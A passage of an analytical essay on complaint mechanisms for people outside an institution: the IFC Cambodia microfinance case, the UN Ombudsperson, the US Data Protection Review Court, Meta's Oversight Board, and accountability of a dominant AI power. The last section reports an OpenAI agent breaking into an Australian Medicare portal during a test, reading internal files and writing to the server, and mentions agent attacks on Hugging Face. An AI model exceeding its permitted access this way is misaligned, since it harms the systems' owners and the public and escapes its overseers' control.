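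But under this argument, IFC would, oddly, have to ask whether a cassava field harms the family next door, yet could ignore, under the same policy, whether the family that planted it loses their land because of the loan. CAO also found the separate system weak in practice. IFC reviewed the lenders' rules on client protection before investing, but rarely interviewed borrowers and did not check afterwards whether the lenders followed those rules. IFC says it does monitor them, through annual visits and operational reviews.

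Reasonable people could read the text either way, so it matters a great deal who made the final decision. IFC first raised its argument about scope with the Board in June 2023, when it tried to stop the investigation. The rules for that kind of review barred the Board from "making a judgement on the merits of the complaint", as The Diplomat (2023) pointed out, and IFC withdrew its request a month later. CAO then spent two years investigating. In June 2026 the Board accepted essentially the same argument when it overrode CAO's finding.

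The Board had approved the investments, so it was ruling on its own conduct. It had also approved the policy and can fairly say it knows what the policy meant, but it could have accepted the finding and narrowed the policy for future loans. CAO published the Board's decisions in July, and one of them leaves open whether the policy should cover any part of consumer protection when the Board next updates it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the policy's coverage had always been clear.

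### What the complainants were offered

The plan that the Board approved for the 18 borrowers was close to what IFC had been offering them for years.

| Date | What IFC offered | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | To help get the lenders to review each case | No outside check announced |
| February 2026 | A consultant to take each case through the lender's own complaint channel, but no formal action plan | The Group's evaluators, as part of wider reviews |
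| June 2026 | A local facilitator, possible changes to loan terms, and help using national complaint services | CAO |

The complaint almost certainly led to these offers, since IFC had not known about the borrowers. It is less clear what the borrowers gained from the investigation. CAO will monitor the plan, which is a real improvement, and Cambodia opened two national services for financial disputes during the case. But the borrowers' representatives turned down IFC's help in 2022, and the borrowers waited more than three years for a somewhat firmer version of it. They had reason to hope for more, because CAO later recommended a program for all indebted borrowers of these lenders that could include debt forgiveness.

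IFC rejected loan forgiveness, saying that neither Cambodian rules nor good industry practice required it. But IFC also noted in a footnote that the industry's standards provide for lenders to write off loans in exceptional cases of distress. By November 2025, only 11 of the 18 still owed money to these lenders. The other seven have no loan to restructure, and several people had already sold the land they lived on. For them, the plan mostly offers help in making another complaint.

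Some borrowers who complained later and chose mediation seem to have done better, or at least reached an outcome faster. In December 2025, CAO closed part of a complaint against two of the lenders after both sides said they had settled it (CAO, 2025). That same month, CAO reported that another Cambodian case had been through mediation and monitoring.

### Measures for the whole industry

IFC's strongest reply to its critics is that it did a lot for borrowers in general. It helped create a national credit bureau, which opened in 2012, and lending guidelines that the industry adopted in 2016. Both came before the 2022 complaint, so they can't count as effects of it.

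Other measures can be traced to the case, at least in part. IFC says it trained lenders in handling complaints and preventing reprisals "in response to the CAO case". It also says that, because the investigation confirmed a need for closer monitoring, it is introducing formal checks before and after it invests in lenders to small businesses and consumers anywhere in the world. This is the best evidence that the case reached step three, because IFC itself links a new general rule to the investigation. But an internal evaluation in 2023 had recommended similar improvements, and the new checks were not yet complete when IFC described them.

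The certification of credit officers is a weaker example. Cambodia's banking institute introduced it in 2022, and IFC began helping with the curriculum in 2023. *Cambodia Strengthens Ethical Lending with Nationwide Responsible Lending Certification* (Association of Banks in Cambodia, 2026) reports enrolment of more than 52,000 and a pass rate of 89 percent. In June 2026 the Board promised to improve the program, but this mostly continued existing work.

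Certificates don't show that lenders treat people better, either. Amret received the highest grade of an international client-protection certificate in 2025 and reports full compliance with its code of conduct. Yet Amret has confirmed that, about a year before it received the certificate, one of its officers suggested that a 14-year-old should work to repay her parents' loan. One officer among thousands doesn't prove that the certificate is worthless. A useful measure of the industry would be how many families sell land or take children out of school to repay a loan, and how that number changes from year to year.

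All six lenders have complaint channels, which have the same problem. CAO found that IFC generally confirmed that these channels existed without examining how they worked, much as American judges have accepted employers' grievance procedures. Borrowers told CAO that complaining could set off a "fact-finding process" meant to intimidate them. IFC reports that 17 of the 18 had not known they could complain to their lender. It cites this as a reason to publicize the channels, and the plan it described in February would have sent the 18 cases through them.

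Cambodia's new Financial Consumer Center received 276 complaints in the first nine months of 2025 and resolved 81 percent of them. That high resolution rate means very little when so few people complained in a country with about 1.47 million microfinance borrowers. These early results may not predict how the center will do later.

### From a general finding to separate cases

CAO broadened the complaint from 18 households to findings about 13 investments and IFC's approach to a whole line of business. The Board then narrowed the matter back to 18 people and, a few weeks later, offered 11 others the same help instead of an investigation.

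IFC agreed that the borrowers' troubles came from "systemic gaps", including weak regulation, poverty and the pandemic, and concluded that no single loan could be blamed. This is partly true, because each borrower had used several lenders over many years. But IFC used this explanation to deny responsibility, and then offered a remedy only to individuals. Critics who insist that a harm is structural should therefore also say which institution's rules produced it, because otherwise the institution may agree with them and still deny responsibility.

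IFC also argued that helping borrowers beyond the 18 would undermine the lenders' own complaint channels. On that reasoning, one complaint channel justifies limiting what another can provide. A borrower who distrusts her lender would still have to complain to that lender so that its channel could develop.

The difference in cost probably explains much of the Board's choice. Restructuring the debts of at most 18 households is trivial for an institution that, by CAO's count, has lent $6.2 billion to about 330 microfinance and small-business lenders in two decades. A finding that its main policy protects these lenders' borrowers could have affected nearly all of that lending. The ruler in the invented example follows the same pattern, granting complaints that require little and refusing those that require a lot. The Board may also have believed IFC's reading of the policy, and its public statement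 doesn't show which motive mattered more.

The July order required CAO to suspend similar cases and accept no new ones, which went further than refusing an expensive complaint. CAO listed nine affected cases in Cambodia, ICIJ counted ten, and both counted one in Rwanda. Arna Hartmann, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University and has long worked on accountability at development banks, told ICIJ that CAO would now have to send people back to IFC's managers. The four-step scale has no step for this result, in which a complaint gains something for the people who made it but leaves the next group with less recourse.

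### After the refusal

There is little sign that the complaint absorbed the protest. LICADHO and Equitable Cambodia kept publishing research on microfinance while CAO investigated. However, they declined to join a consultation that the United Nations and Cambodia's central bank began in 2023, which agreed 22 priorities for reform. Perhaps the complaint took up their time, or perhaps they feared that the consultation was more likely than the complaint to absorb their protest.

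The Board's decision then gave campaigners a new cause. More than 60 groups and experts signed a statement, according to ICIJ, and Accountability Counsel soon put the number at over 100. In August, in CENTRAL's *Indigenous Communities, CSOs Tell World Bank* (2026), Indigenous communities and their allies demanded a remedy and an end to harmful lending. James Militzer argued in *Is the World Bank to Blame for the Cambodian Microfinance Crisis?* (2026) that the Bank and IFC bear considerable responsibility for borrowers' debts. The case supports the argument that a refusal can help people organize, but the refusal took four years, and borrowers kept losing land in the meantime.

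The dispute about land and debt had become largely a dispute about procedure, which may have been a subtler kind of absorption. Inclusive Development International's *World Bank Board Denies Recourse to Millions of Victims of Predatory Lending* asked the Board to explain its decision, publish how each member voted, accept CAO's findings and make a proper plan, clarify what would happen to other cases, and say who would run CAO. Only one of these demands is directly about relief for borrowers. Campaigners still had good reason to defend CAO, since they have much less leverage without it.

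The case also indirectly supports the charge of legitimation. Accountability Counsel, which wants complaint bodies to succeed, asked how anyone could trust the Group's "commitment to accountability" after the Board overruled its own investigators. In asking this, it assumed that CAO had given people a reason to trust the Group, and so that the Group had been getting some credit for having CAO. This is close to Schäfer's description of the Panel as a source of legitimacy, though Accountability Counsel presumably thinks the Group deserved the credit as long as the Board respected CAO's findings.

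If advocates have stopped trusting the Group, that also fits Thompson's claim that plainly partial law legitimates nobody. But the people who signed these statements monitor the Bank professionally. Nobody has measured whether donor governments, investors or Cambodian villagers now think less of it, and most borrowers have probably never heard of CAO. After overruling CAO, the Board continued to affirm "the importance of a strong, independent accountability mechanism". That commitment became harder to believe when Ferretti (2026) wrote in *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti* that she was leaving "in the wake of the Board's decision".

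Park's argument raises the question of how the United States voted on the Board's decision. It did more than any other government to create the complaint bodies, and it is still the largest shareholder. If it supported the decision, the bodies' main protector has turned against them. If it opposed the decision and lost, its influence has declined. Campaigners were still asking for the voting record after the decision, and without it nobody outside the Board can tell which happened.

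### One complaint body in place of three

The same month, the Boards approved the merger of the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and CAO, which had been controversial even before the decision on Cambodia. The Bank said the merger would make the process "simpler and clearer for complainants to navigate". Inclusive Development International called the merger hasty. Stephanie Amoako of Accountability Counsel asked whether a combined body would have the power and independent leadership to do its work.

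The Bank has a reasonable argument for merging the complaint bodies, since a villager shouldn't need to know which arm of the World Bank Group financed a road before she can complain about it. The Bridge case also supports a merger, because a single body that had investigated the abuse in Uganda might have warned IFC to look for the same risk in Bridge's schools.

But the existing bodies have different rules, so the effect will depend on which rules the new body adopts. If it lets one person file, decides for itself whether to investigate, and monitors action plans, as CAO does, people who complain about the Bank's public projects will be better off. If it adopts the Panel's rules on these points, people harmed by IFC's investments will lose protections they have now.

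Even the more generous rules would not have changed the outcome in Cambodia, because CAO already had them and the Board still decided what the policy meant after CAO had applied it. To prevent that, the new body would need either a rule that the Board can change or clarify a policy only for future cases, or an outside arbitrator to settle disputes about what a policy covers. Companies with union contracts accept such arbitrators, but they do so because a strike would cost them more.

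In November 2026, The World reported from Ratanakiri that farmers there were still reeling from the Board's decision. The Board had said in June that managers would present their approach to protecting microfinance borrowers "over the coming months". Until the Board discusses that approach, borrowers can take new complaints about these lenders to the lenders themselves or to Cambodia's own services, but not to CAO.

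## Complaint bodies for foreigners at the Security Council, in US intelligence and at Meta

The World Bank's Board could overrule CAO on Cambodia because no outsider had the power to stop it. The UN Security Council and the US government each created a complaint body after European judges threatened something they needed, so each has less freedom in dealing with that body. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created a third under public pressure, though no court forced it to. All three bodies hear complaints from people who have no vote in the institution they are complaining about.

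### Kadi and the terrorist list

In October 2001, a committee of the Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people and groups linked to al-Qaida. Every UN member then had to freeze his assets, and the EU did so by regulation. Nobody showed him the evidence. To get off the list, he needed a government to take up his case and all fifteen committee members to agree.

Kadi sued in the EU's courts. A lower court ruled in 2005 that it had almost no power to review a measure the Council required. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice disagreed. It said it could not review the Council's resolution but could review the EU regulation that carried it out. It held that the regulation violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to have a court review his case, and to keep his property. The Court gave the EU three months to fix the violations. The EU sent Kadi a short summary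 of the reasons for his listing, invited his comments, and froze his assets again. He sued again, won in 2010, and won the final appeal in July 2013.

These judgments threatened the whole list because the Council has to rely on governments to freeze bank accounts, and European governments now had to choose between obeying their own highest court and meeting their duties under the UN Charter. If other people on the list had sued as Kadi did and won, European banks would have had to release money that the Council had ordered frozen. Judges elsewhere were also losing patience, and in 2009 a Canadian judge compared the position of a man on the list to that of Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*.

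### How the Ombudsperson's recommendation came to stand

In December 2009 the Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson to review petitions from people on the al-Qaida list, which now also covers the Islamic State. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, became the first Ombudsperson in 2010. At first she could describe a case to the committee but not recommend whether to remove the petitioner, and any one member could still keep the petitioner on the list. In September 2010 the EU's General Court ruled for Kadi and found that the Ombudsperson's review was no substitute for a court.

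In June 2011, the Council reversed the voting rule that had let a single government on the committee keep somebody on the list. The Ombudsperson now spends about four months collecting information from governments and two more talking to the petitioner, usually including a meeting. The Ombudsperson then advises the committee whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. If the advice is to remove the petitioner, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep them or one member refers the matter to the full Council, where the dispute becomes public and the permanent members have vetoes. In the office's first decade, the committee never overturned a recommendation to remove someone, and no member referred one to the Council.

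Petitioners learn the accusations against them and can answer them, which Kadi could not do in 2001. But they don't receive the full report or see the intelligence that governments share in confidence. The Ombudsperson can't force a government to share information, though this may help petitioners, since a listing is harder to justify when the government withholds its evidence.

### Fewer removals since 2018

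Most petitioners have succeeded. The United Nations (2024) counted 102 petitions that had gone through the whole process, of which the committee granted 71, or 70 percent. The share was higher in the early years. In February 2018, the United Nations (2018) counted 57 successes in 74 cases, or 77 percent. The difference between the two counts shows a much sharper fall than the percentages suggest:

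(71 − 57) / (102 − 74) = 14 / 28 = 50%

By early 2018, 28 organizations had succeeded. The total was still 28 when the United Nations reported again in 2021 and early 2024 (United Nations, 2021, 2024).

The fall may have happened because the strongest cases came first. Many early petitioners were listed in the months after September 11, often on thin evidence, whereas later ones may have had closer ties to the Islamic State. Governments may also have started to document new listings better because they knew someone would check. Either explanation would suggest that the office works. But the office may also have become more deferential, and the totals can't rule that out.

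The Council has made little open effort to weaken the office, but it has also done little to protect it. Ombudspersons have worked under consultancy contracts from the UN Secretariat, and several have complained that this leaves them vulnerable. After the second Ombudsperson left in August 2017, the post stayed empty for nearly a year. During that time, the office could report only that it had "informally started to gather information" on its newest petition.

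### Restraint that also saved the list

A critic could say that the Council created the office to protect its list from the courts. The timing supports this, since both reforms followed judgments for Kadi. The committee removed him in October 2012 after he petitioned the Ombudsperson, nine months before his final victory in court. The office tends to remove the people most likely to win a lawsuit, and the EU has kept enforcing the rest of the list.

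But the office took the place of these lawsuits by giving petitioners what they wanted. The Council's record suggests that it would not have granted their requests without the office. Between 2008 and 2010, under pressure from the same courts, the committee reviewed all 488 names then on its al-Qaida and Taliban lists and removed 45, or 9 percent. Petitioners presumably have better cases than the average person on the lists, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, much of the gap probably comes from an outsider's review of the evidence and the new voting rule.

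Even with the office in place, the European Court of Justice held in 2013 that the UN procedure still fell short of effective judicial protection, and that European courts must check whether evidence supports at least one of the reasons for a listing. In Kadi's case, it found that none of the reasons had evidence behind them. The Council therefore needed both a respectable procedure and results that would not embarrass it in court.

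On the four-step scale, the office has reached step one about 71 times. The 2011 voting rule is a change in a general rule, but the courts deserve the credit. The Ombudsperson has no say over what counts as association with al-Qaida, or over the Council's other sanctions lists. People on those other lists can use only a Focal Point, which handles their petitions but makes no recommendation of its own. The Council kept most of its control except where European judges had threatened it.

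### Schrems and the search for an American remedy

The US government wanted to keep personal data flowing from Europe. EU law lets companies send such data freely to a foreign country only if the European Commission finds that the country protects it adequately. The Court of Justice takes this to mean protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how much data US agencies were collecting on foreigners through American technology companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook's transfers, and in 2015 the Court struck down the first transatlantic data agreement.

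The second agreement, Privacy Shield, gave Europeans an ombudsperson at the US State Department. The Court struck down the agreement in July 2020, in Schrems II. It found that US law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not a real remedy. The ombudsperson reported to the Secretary of State, had no special protection against dismissal, and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

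President Biden's administration designed the next body, the Data Protection Review Court, to meet those objections. In October 2022 Biden ordered the agencies to collect only what was necessary and proportionate, and the Attorney General set up the court. In July 2023 the Commission approved a third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, on this basis. Thousands of companies rely on it, and *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) quotes an American official who links it to a $9.8 trillion economic relationship.

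### A court that gives everyone the same answer

The review court is part of the executive branch, despite its name. It is open only to people whose countries the Attorney General has designated, so far the EU members, a few of their neighbours and Britain. Someone in Brazil or India may be just as exposed to American surveillance but has no right to complain. Europeans got the right because their courts could stop data transfers to the United States. In Selznick's study, the Tennessee Valley Authority likewise made concessions only to outsiders who could harm it.

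Suppose a journalist in Lyon thinks an American agency is reading her email. She complains to the French data protection authority, which passes the complaint to an official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. She doesn't have to prove that anyone collected her data. The official investigates and can order the agency to fix any violation. She or the agency can then ask the review court to reconsider the case. Three judges from outside the government read the classified file. A special advocate argues for her interests but is not her lawyer and can't tell her what is in the file. The judges can issue a binding order for the agency to delete her data or stop collecting it.

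She then receives a standard reply that the review either found no violation or led to an order for appropriate remediation. The reply neither confirms nor denies that anyone was watching her. Another journalist whose email no agency had ever collected would get the same reply.

The government has a good reason for this secrecy, since a spy could otherwise file a complaint to find out whether he was under surveillance. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the court ever rules against an agency. The journalist can't use the result in a newspaper or a lawsuit, or compare it with anyone else's. The government could publish the yearly number of orders without naming anyone, but that would keep individual results secret only if there were many complainants.

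In March 2026, *EU citizens file two complaints under EU-US Data Privacy Framework* (Newman, 2026) reported an American official's statement that the framework had produced two complaints, one still pending. Even if both concerned surveillance, that is two in almost three years from a population of about 450 million. The framework may have had little to correct, but people also seldom know that an agency has their data, and they have little reason to file if they know what the reply will be.

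### Latombe's challenge

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's approval of the framework. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies collected data in bulk without anyone's prior permission. Hogan Lovells' *Transatlantic data transfers* notes that these issues had already helped bring down Privacy Shield.

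The General Court rejected his case in September 2025. It found that the limits on the Attorney General's power to remove the review court's judges were sufficient. It also held that bulk collection did not need prior permission as long as a court could review it afterwards, and it accepted that the review court could do this. The review court thus helped to justify a very large surveillance program after handling at most a couple of complaints. American judges have been similarly generous to employers' grievance procedures.

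The judges also considered only whether American protection was adequate "on the date of adoption" of the Commission's decision, in July 2023, and found that it was, as Engadget's *European court rules in favor of the latest US and EU data* quotes the ruling. In January 2025, the Trump administration removed three of the five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the American agency that was supposed to review the complaint system every year. This left the board without a quorum and disrupted its reviews, according to Satish (2026), in *Third Time’s the Charm?*. The board still had no quorum at the time of the judgment, The Record's *European court rejects challenge US-EU data transfer agreement* reported, so the court approved the design of the complaint body while one of its main safeguards was missing.

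Latombe appealed in October 2025 and, according to Baker McKenzie's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework still business as usual*, kept his arguments about the judges' independence and bulk collection. He told Scott that Europeans have fewer rights than Americans "because at least the American can appeal". He is partly right, because the review court's decisions are final. But an American who can't show that an agency collected her data usually can't get an ordinary court to hear her case, whereas the journalist in Lyon can complain without such proof.

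The US Supreme Court created a second threat when, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it upheld the president's removal of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) member without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that companies make under the framework, and the European Commission's approval had referred explicitly to the FTC's independence. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, took the strongest line in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. In July 2026, European data protection authorities asked the European Commission to review the framework.

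Officials on both sides played this down at a conference in November (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). A Commission official said that the ruling mostly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. The FTC does handle the commercial side, but the review court's judges are hardly better protected from dismissal, because their protection comes from an executive order and a regulation, which a president can change without Congress.

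On 19 November 2026, Latombe's appeal was still pending, Schrems's lawyers were drafting another challenge, and more than 3,700 companies were using the framework. The review court has not visibly inconvenienced anyone. If it ordered an agency to delete a valuable database and the White House responded by changing the rules, outsiders might see the new rules without knowing what prompted them.

### Meta's board and the posts it decides

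Meta, then called Facebook, announced its Oversight Board in 2018. The company was facing anger over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users, and over its failure to control hate speech during the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar. According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, people inside the company also accepted that a group of executives should not make such important decisions alone. Executives may also have been glad to let somebody else take the blame for unpopular decisions.

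The Oversight Board consists of academics, former politicians, journalists and others from around the world. Meta funds it through a trust and can't take back money it has already committed. A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to restore a post or take one down. The Board chooses which cases to hear and publishes its reasons. Its decision on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law (Oversight Board, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world*, 2024). The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must respond within 60 days but can reject them.

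A case from Cambodia shows the difference. In 2023 the Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta took down the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

Very few people who appeal to Meta's Oversight Board get a decision. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions in 2024, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. In 31 of the 65, Meta reversed itself after learning that the Board had picked the case, and the Board issued only a short summary, so selection alone was enough to get some posts restored. The Board matters to everyone else only if it gets Meta to change its rules, which it has no power to order.

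### How many recommendations Meta carried out

By August 2025 the Board had made 317 recommendations. According to its annual report, 74 percent were "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". The detailed figures can be counted in several other ways, which give different percentages.

| What counts as success | Recommendations | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta did it | 60 | 19% |
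| Published information shows that Meta did at least part of it | 107 | 34% |
| The same, plus those on which Meta reports progress | 196 | 62% |
| The same, plus those Meta says it has done or already did | 243 | 77% |

The last row is slightly higher than the Board's own 74 percent. Four months later, the Board wrote in its five-year report that Meta "has implemented 75%" of its recommendations, which is true only on the loosest definition of "implemented". Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* repeated the figure and concluded that it "underlines the value of the process". Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure, 80 percent, for the share of recommendations that Meta had agreed to implement or explore. Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner (2026) in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Of the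 89 recommendations listed in that report's appendix, Meta classed 21 as complete.

Even 60 changes are a considerable achievement for a body that can only advise, because some affected millions of people. Meta now tells users which rule a post broke and lets many first offenders take a short course instead of a penalty. After the Board examined a program that gave influential accounts extra reviews before Meta removed their posts, Meta cut the time for nearly all these reviews by 96 percent. These changes belong at step three. The Board answers the charge of individualization better than most complaint bodies do, because it uses individual posts to examine the rules behind them.

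The Board's measurements of the benefits are sometimes weaker. Meta used to remove most posts that applied the Arabic word *shaheed*, loosely "martyr", to anybody it had classed as dangerous, and the word led to more removals than any other. After Meta relaxed the rule on the Board's advice, the Board found a 19.5 percent increase in daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. But it compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, and war in the Middle East could have changed how often people used the word. Meta also relaxed its moderation generally midway through the second period.

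Meta can also adopt a recommendation without fulfilling its purpose. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to create a framework for measuring how well it protects elections and to publish the results. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had created one. In October 2026, after Meta had wrongly removed an account of the American "No Kings" protest movement and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still published no figures on whether its enforcement worked. Meta instead published totals of accounts removed and advertisements stored.

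### The changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the largest change to its moderation since the Board began work. Meta would stop paying outside fact-checkers in the United States, let users add "community notes" to misleading posts, and stop scanning for less serious violations. The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reported that Meta also dropped rules against calling gay people mentally ill and calling women "household objects or property". Zuckerberg said the old system had made too many mistakes, but Meta published no error rates to support this.

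Meta did not consult the Board, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'*. In April the Board made 17 recommendations and said Meta had acted "hastily". Consulting it first would probably have changed little, because Meta could have ignored the advice, but critics would have had the Board's objections before the decision instead of three months after.

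Meta later asked the Oversight Board only which countries to leave out when it expanded community notes abroad. The Board therefore did not judge the decision to end American fact-checking, as MLex's *Meta warned that community notes may fall short in tackling misinformation* (2026) noted. The Board's *Board Provides Country-Level Factors to Guide Community Notes Rollout* (March 2026) was still fairly critical, warning of serious risks in repressive countries, during some elections and in conflicts. The Board also asked Meta to submit its criteria for each country every six months.

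Meta answered in June that it was "implementing in part". In *Community Notes PAO* (2026), it promised to update the Board on any criteria it considered, but it did not accept the six-month schedule. In September it began tests in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela. An association of fact-checkers said that the tests disregarded the Board's advice, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*. That criticism may prove right, but it is a little early, because Meta was not showing the notes to users during the tests and had not yet ended its fact-checking there. Meta did say that it expected the notes to replace fact-checking if they worked.

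In May 2026 Meta added $13 million to fund the Board through 2028, as CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* reported. About a month earlier, the newsletter Platformer had reported that Meta was considering dropping the Board, according to Social Media Today. The trust protects the Board from sudden punishment for one decision, but Meta can still decline to renew the funding every few years, and the members know this when they decide how hard to criticize the company.

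The Board still challenges Meta, though. Besides its statement on elections, it told Meta in June 2026 that the way it bans accounts raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). Meta had asked for that review, the first of its kind.

### Enforcement, publicity and general rules

The three bodies have almost opposite strengths.

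| | UN Ombudsperson | Data Protection Review Court | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside enforcement | European courts can stop Europe from enforcing a listing | The EU's top court can end the data agreement | None |
| What the public learns | Totals and results | Almost nothing | Full reasons, and the fate of each recommendation |
| Power over one case | Advice that stands unless overturned | Binding orders | Binding orders |
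| Power over general rules | None | None | Advice |

Outside enforcement explains why the first two bodies exist and why they gained more independence than their creators first offered, but its effect depends on what the judges examine. In Kadi's case, the European judges looked at whether there was any evidence against him, so the Council had to worry about getting individual listings right. In Latombe's case, they looked at how the Americans had designed the review court, a test the US government can pass even if the review court never helps anyone. No European judge can examine the result of an individual complaint, because even the complainant doesn't know it.

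Publicity was enough to get Meta to change many rules, but most of those changes did not conflict with what it wanted. The effect of publicity also depends on the audience. In 2018 Meta's critics wanted more control over harmful posts, and the company responded with a board. In January 2025 Meta was widely thought to be trying to please the incoming Trump administration, which wanted less control and gave little weight to the Board's published reasoning. The effect of a European court's judgment would not have depended on the audience in the same way.

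None of the three bodies can order a change in a general rule. The Ombudsperson can remove a person from the terrorist list but can't narrow the grounds for listing. The review court applies limits on surveillance that were set by a president and that a president can change. Congress recently renewed the law that lets agencies collect foreigners' data from American companies. European judges have so far influenced the general rules more than any of the complaint bodies has.

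Three cases can't prove that any one of these features makes the difference, since the institutions differ in many other ways. But they show that pressure from a court can help people the court can't protect. Anyone on the al-Qaida list may petition the Ombudsperson, including someone who has never owned anything in Europe and could not have sued there. The Americans designed a narrower remedy, which covers only complaints from the countries they needed to satisfy.

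## Whether a complaint channel would restrain a dominant AI power

The Security Council needed European governments to freeze the accounts of people on its terrorist list, so it improved its procedure for those people. An AI hegemon is a state, company or alliance whose lead in AI lets it set terms for people who have no vote in it. It might need very little from the people who complain about it. No AI hegemon with a complaint channel exists, so any claim about how one would behave is an inference from weaker institutions and a few events in 2026.

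The United States comes closest to being a leading state, since its government has begun to decide which foreigners may use its companies' best models. A single company could hold the same position if its rivals fell far enough behind. An alliance could too. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, from a US-led group, calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security", and the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* says AI should rest on "trusted collaboration". Countries outside such a group might depend on it without any say in its terms.

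Outsiders would probably complain most about losing access to a model or never getting it. They would also complain about harm that the hegemon's systems did in their countries, and about the terms on which they depended on it. For example, a health ministry that had moved its records onto the hegemon's software might face a price rise and have no easy way to leave.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

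On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This was the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

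The government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic believed officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. News Anyway reported in *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) that company officials went to Washington to argue their case, and that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The Financial Times, cited in *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and fix them. Fable 5 came back for everyone, but Mythos 5 only for a vetted set of American organizations.

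Foreign users got Fable 5 back because an American company wanted to sell it to them. Anthropic could negotiate with the government or sue it. In a separate dispute that year, a federal judge temporarily blocked the Defense Secretary from labelling the company a supply chain risk. A foreign hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have had to hope that Anthropic's interests matched its own.

A complaint body would also have struggled to judge the order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the government acted by unpublished letter, without inviting comment from those affected, and that no published standard linked test results to restrictions. Most complaint bodies ask whether an institution followed its own rules, and here they would have had none to apply. The title of Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller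 AI labs aren't happy*, indicates that the problem continued after the controls ended. Hoefer also gives the best defence of moving quickly, which is that a government can't take back a dangerous capability once it has spread.

### The Medicare portal

A different difficulty arose that same month, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did harm in Australia that nobody there knew about. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) was researching medical spending for an internal test. It broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

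OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of agent runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The review followed a July attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at the agency, which is in charge of Medicare, noticed the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

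OpenAI reported its own breach by emailing a channel meant for the public. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Even if OpenAI had run an excellent complaint office for foreigners, Australians would have had no reason to write to it, because they did not know about the breach.

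The public might have waited even longer, because on 18 September the Services Australia official handling the case wrote that he would seek agreement that OpenAI "will not put anything in public domain" unless both sides consented. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government also had a taskforce investigate whether OpenAI had committed a crime. Government sources thought this unlikely, according to a report by Australia's ABC relayed in *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, an article by the Russian news site The Insider. The main route to redress was therefore between the two leaders, and Australians could use it only through their government.

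### What the Australian inquiry achieved

Parliament had set up a committee on AI in August, before anyone in the government knew of the breach. At a hearing on 6 October, Kwon apologized. He said that OpenAI now monitored training in real time and would notify the people affected before it fully understood an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is a big improvement on the summer, but it happened the week before the hearing, so the hearing can't have caused it. Albanese's public anger may have caused it, along with the pressure on OpenAI elsewhere.

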